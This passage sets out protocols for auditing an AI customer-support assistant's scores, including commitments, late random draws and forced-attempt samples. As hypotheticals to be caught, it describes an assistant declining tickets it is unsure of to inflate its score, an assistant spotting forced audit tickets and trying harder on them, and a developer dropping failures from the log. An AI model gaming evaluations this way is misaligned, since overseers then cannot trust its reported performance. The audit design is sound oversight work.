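The auditor still has to prove that it made the draw fairly and didn't change it later. Kroll and colleagues recommend a cryptographic commitment, in which the auditor runs a secret through a standard function and publishes the short code that comes out. Nobody can work back from the code to the secret, and the auditor can't find a different secret that produces the same code. When the auditor later reveals the secret, anyone can check that it matches the code.

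A complete audit could go as follows.

1. The auditor publishes the pool of ten features with exact definitions, such as whether a word count includes the customer's signature. It also publishes the odds, the penalty, the reference rates, and the program that makes the draw and calculates the scores.
2. The auditor generates a long secret number at random and publishes its fingerprint. It also names a source of public random numbers and a future time.
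3. At that time, the public source produces a second number. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, publishes new random numbers every few minutes.
4. The program combines the two numbers into a seed, a starting value that fully determines the draw. The auditor now knows which two features it will use, and nobody else does.
5. The assistant handles its tickets, and a log records them.
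6. At the end of the quarter, the auditor copies the log and publishes a fingerprint of it.
7. The auditor reveals its secret number. Anyone can check it against the fingerprint from step 2, add the public number, run the program and get the same two features.
8. The auditor calculates the score, and the developer repeats the calculation on its own tickets.

The secret number is long and random so that a developer can't feasibly work out the chosen pair from the published fingerprint. There are only 45 pairs, so if the auditor fingerprinted the pair alone, a developer could make a fingerprint of each and see which one matched.

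The public number protects developers from the auditor. If the secret number alone decided the draw, the auditor could try different numbers until the draw selected length, and only then publish a fingerprint. To prevent this, the auditor must fix its secret number before the public one exists. Using a seed also removes much of the difficulty of reproducing a random process, because anyone who has the seed can replay the draw exactly.

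An auditor could still cheat by publishing several fingerprints and later revealing only the most convenient secret, so a public register should allow only one fingerprint per audit. An auditor that examines many developers could also reorder them to choose which draw each one gets. Kroll and colleagues describe this problem for decisions in general, and one of their safeguards is to mix into each seed an identifier that the decision-maker can't change. In an audit, the developer's registration number would serve this purpose.

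After seeing an awkward result, the auditor could also claim to have lost its secret number. Kroll and colleagues note that a commitment can't prevent this, although an oversight body could punish the auditor and assume the worst. Cancelling the audit whenever the number is lost would be a bad rule, because an auditor could then protect a favoured developer by claiming to have lost it. Leaving a sealed copy with a court or a second auditor would be safer, though the number could then leak from there too.

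An auditor usually can't publish the whole log because support tickets contain private information. Kroll and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which would let an auditor prove that a score follows from the committed log and program without showing anyone the tickets. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes a similar system for surveillance, in which judges, police and companies publish commitments to their actions and later prove that they behaved consistently. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* describes audits in which both the records and the rules stay secret and nobody can back-date an entry. A case-mix auditor can use a simpler method because its draw becomes public anyway. Letting a second auditor see the tickets and repeat the calculation may be enough.

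These tools show only that the auditor followed its own procedure. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity and distinguish it from whether the policy is good. For example, even a correctly run draw will never select length if the pool of covariates doesn't contain it.

The weakest part of the protocol is the secret, which has to be kept for the whole quarter. An employee who knows the draw can sell it by disclosing just two feature names, and the commitment will still verify at the end. Kroll and colleagues cite a similar case in which an employee of an American lottery association installed software on the computer that drew the numbers and used what he learned to buy winning tickets.

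### Drawing after freezing the log

The auditor can avoid keeping a secret by drawing the features at the end. It first publishes the pool, the odds and the program as before, and names a public random number that will appear after the quarter closes. Once the assistant has handled its tickets, the auditor freezes the log by copying it and publishing the copy's fingerprint. The public number appears only after that, and the program uses it to choose two features. The auditor then extracts those features from the frozen tickets and calculates the score.

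No draw exists while the assistant is working, so nobody can leak it, steal it or infer it from earlier scores. The developer faces the same odds and penalty as with a secret draw, so the deterrence condition doesn't change. The auditor can't steer the result either. Manheim suggests this combination, in which the evaluator chooses after the fact using a random procedure it fixed in advance.

Both protocols depend on the log. It should contain the full text of every incoming ticket, its arrival time, the assistant's version, whether the assistant attempted the ticket, and whether it succeeded. The judgement of success has to be in the log before the draw, so that nobody can adjust it once they know which features count. The log also needs any feature in the pool that nobody can reconstruct later, such as how many customers were waiting when the ticket arrived.

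A fingerprint can reveal changes made after the freeze, but not records left out before it. Suppose the assistant attempts 500 short tickets and solves 450. If its developer keeps the log and leaves out 25 of the 50 failures, the observed success rate rises from 90% to about 95%. Kroll and colleagues raise a related problem with the visa lottery, where it is hard to prove that the list of entries contains only real applicants.

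The best protection is for someone other than the developer to record each ticket when it arrives. Otherwise, the auditor can submit test tickets and check whether they appear in the log. If the developer drops one ticket in twenty at random, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 60 test tickets will be missing. A developer that drops only failures is harder to catch, because the auditor would need test tickets that the assistant is likely to get wrong.

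People also have to trust the source of the random number. According to Kroll and colleagues, some distrust NIST's service because of evidence that the agency had standardised a random-number method in which US intelligence very likely had a back door. Physical draws can also be biased, as happened in the 1969 lottery that selected American draftees by birthday. The auditor can combine numbers from several sources, which makes the result unpredictable as long as at least one source is trustworthy.

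If the auditor and the developers supply some of the numbers the program uses to make its draw, each should publish a fingerprint of their number before anyone reveals one. Otherwise, whoever reveals last could try different numbers until the program produced a draw they liked.

The late draw has two drawbacks. The auditor has to store every raw ticket until the end of the quarter, which may conflict with promises to delete customers' data quickly. It also can't start labelling until the draw, so the results arrive later. An auditor with a secret draw can label tickets as they come in, which might matter if it needs to suspend a dangerous system mid-quarter. For ordinary quarterly scores, the late draw seems better because guarding a secret for three months is probably harder than waiting a few more weeks.

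### Forcing attempts

Both kinds of draw miss selection on cues outside the pool. If an assistant gains 15 points by declining tickets when its internal confidence is low, and none of the ten features is related to that confidence, it scores 85% under all 45 pairs of features. Publishing every result would not expose the error, because all 45 scores would be the same 15 points too high.

A forced-attempt sample can reveal this selection even though the auditor can't observe the cue, because the assistant's success rate in that sample averages the true 70%. As the Medicaid comparison showed, the gap between 70% and 85% doesn't by itself prove gaming.

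The auditor needs more forced tickets to find a smaller gap. The following numbers are roughly what the auditor needs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, treating the adjusted score as exact.

| Gap between adjusted score and true rate | Forced tickets needed |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 41 |
| 15 points | 73 |
| 5 points | 660 |

Each forced ticket may leave a customer with a bad answer. With 41 forced tickets, the assistant that normally skips long tickets has to handle about 20 of them and gets about 10 wrong. With 660, it gets about 165 long tickets wrong. A person can answer the customer while the auditor grades the assistant's answer privately, which removes most of the harm but takes staff time. This doesn't work as well for long conversations, because the customer replies to the person's answer rather than the assistant's.

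Sometimes forcing an attempt would be unacceptable, for example if a ticket mentions a medical emergency. The auditor should publish a list of such exceptions before the audit. If developers could add exceptions during the audit, they would have another way to decline hard cases. The score from the sample applies only to tickets that no exception covers.

A forced-attempt sample also doesn't make assistants with different customers comparable. The two equally skilled assistants with 60% and 40% short tickets would still average 74% and 66%. The auditor can bring both to 70% by adjusting for ticket length, and it has no reason to hide this adjustment from developers. Since the assistants didn't choose the tickets in the sample, the covariates only have to account for differences between their customers.

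| | Secret draw with a commitment | Draw after freezing the log | Forced-attempt sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret while the system works | The draw | Nothing | Which tickets are forced |
| Main record needed | Complete log and both fingerprints | Complete log, its fingerprint and the public random number | Complete log and proof that chance picked the forced tickets |
| Whom people must trust | Everyone who knows the draw, and whoever keeps the log | Whoever keeps the log, and at least one random source | Whoever inserts and grades the forced tickets |
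| Selection on a cue outside the pool | Missed unless a drawn feature is related to it | Missed unless a drawn feature is related to it | Visible as a gap between scores |
| Main cost | Protecting the secret | Storage and delay | Bad answers or extra staff |

The sample loses much of its value if the assistant can recognise the forced tickets, because it could then spend more time on them than on ordinary ones. If the extra effort raises its success rate on long tickets from 50% to 80%, the assistant scores 85% on the sample instead of 70%. Its ordinary score is 90%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 5, and the auditor would probably miss a gap that small with only 41 tickets.

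The assistant can easily tell that a ticket is forced if it declines the ticket and the auditor sends it back, or if the option to decline is removed before it sees the ticket.

One solution is to have the assistant answer every ticket and, when it would otherwise decline, attach a recommendation to pass the ticket on. A person handles those tickets as usual, but the assistant's unused answers stay in the log. After the auditor freezes the log, a public random number determines which answers to grade. The assistant can't tell which answers will be graded because the selection happens after it has written them.

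This method takes extra computing, and the assistant may put little effort into answers that it predicts nobody will use. Counting the sample towards the official score gives the developer a reason to prevent low-effort answers. The method also works only where someone can judge an answer without acting on it. If the assistant's job is to issue refunds or repair a customer's account, the auditor may have to force live attempts and make them look like ordinary work.
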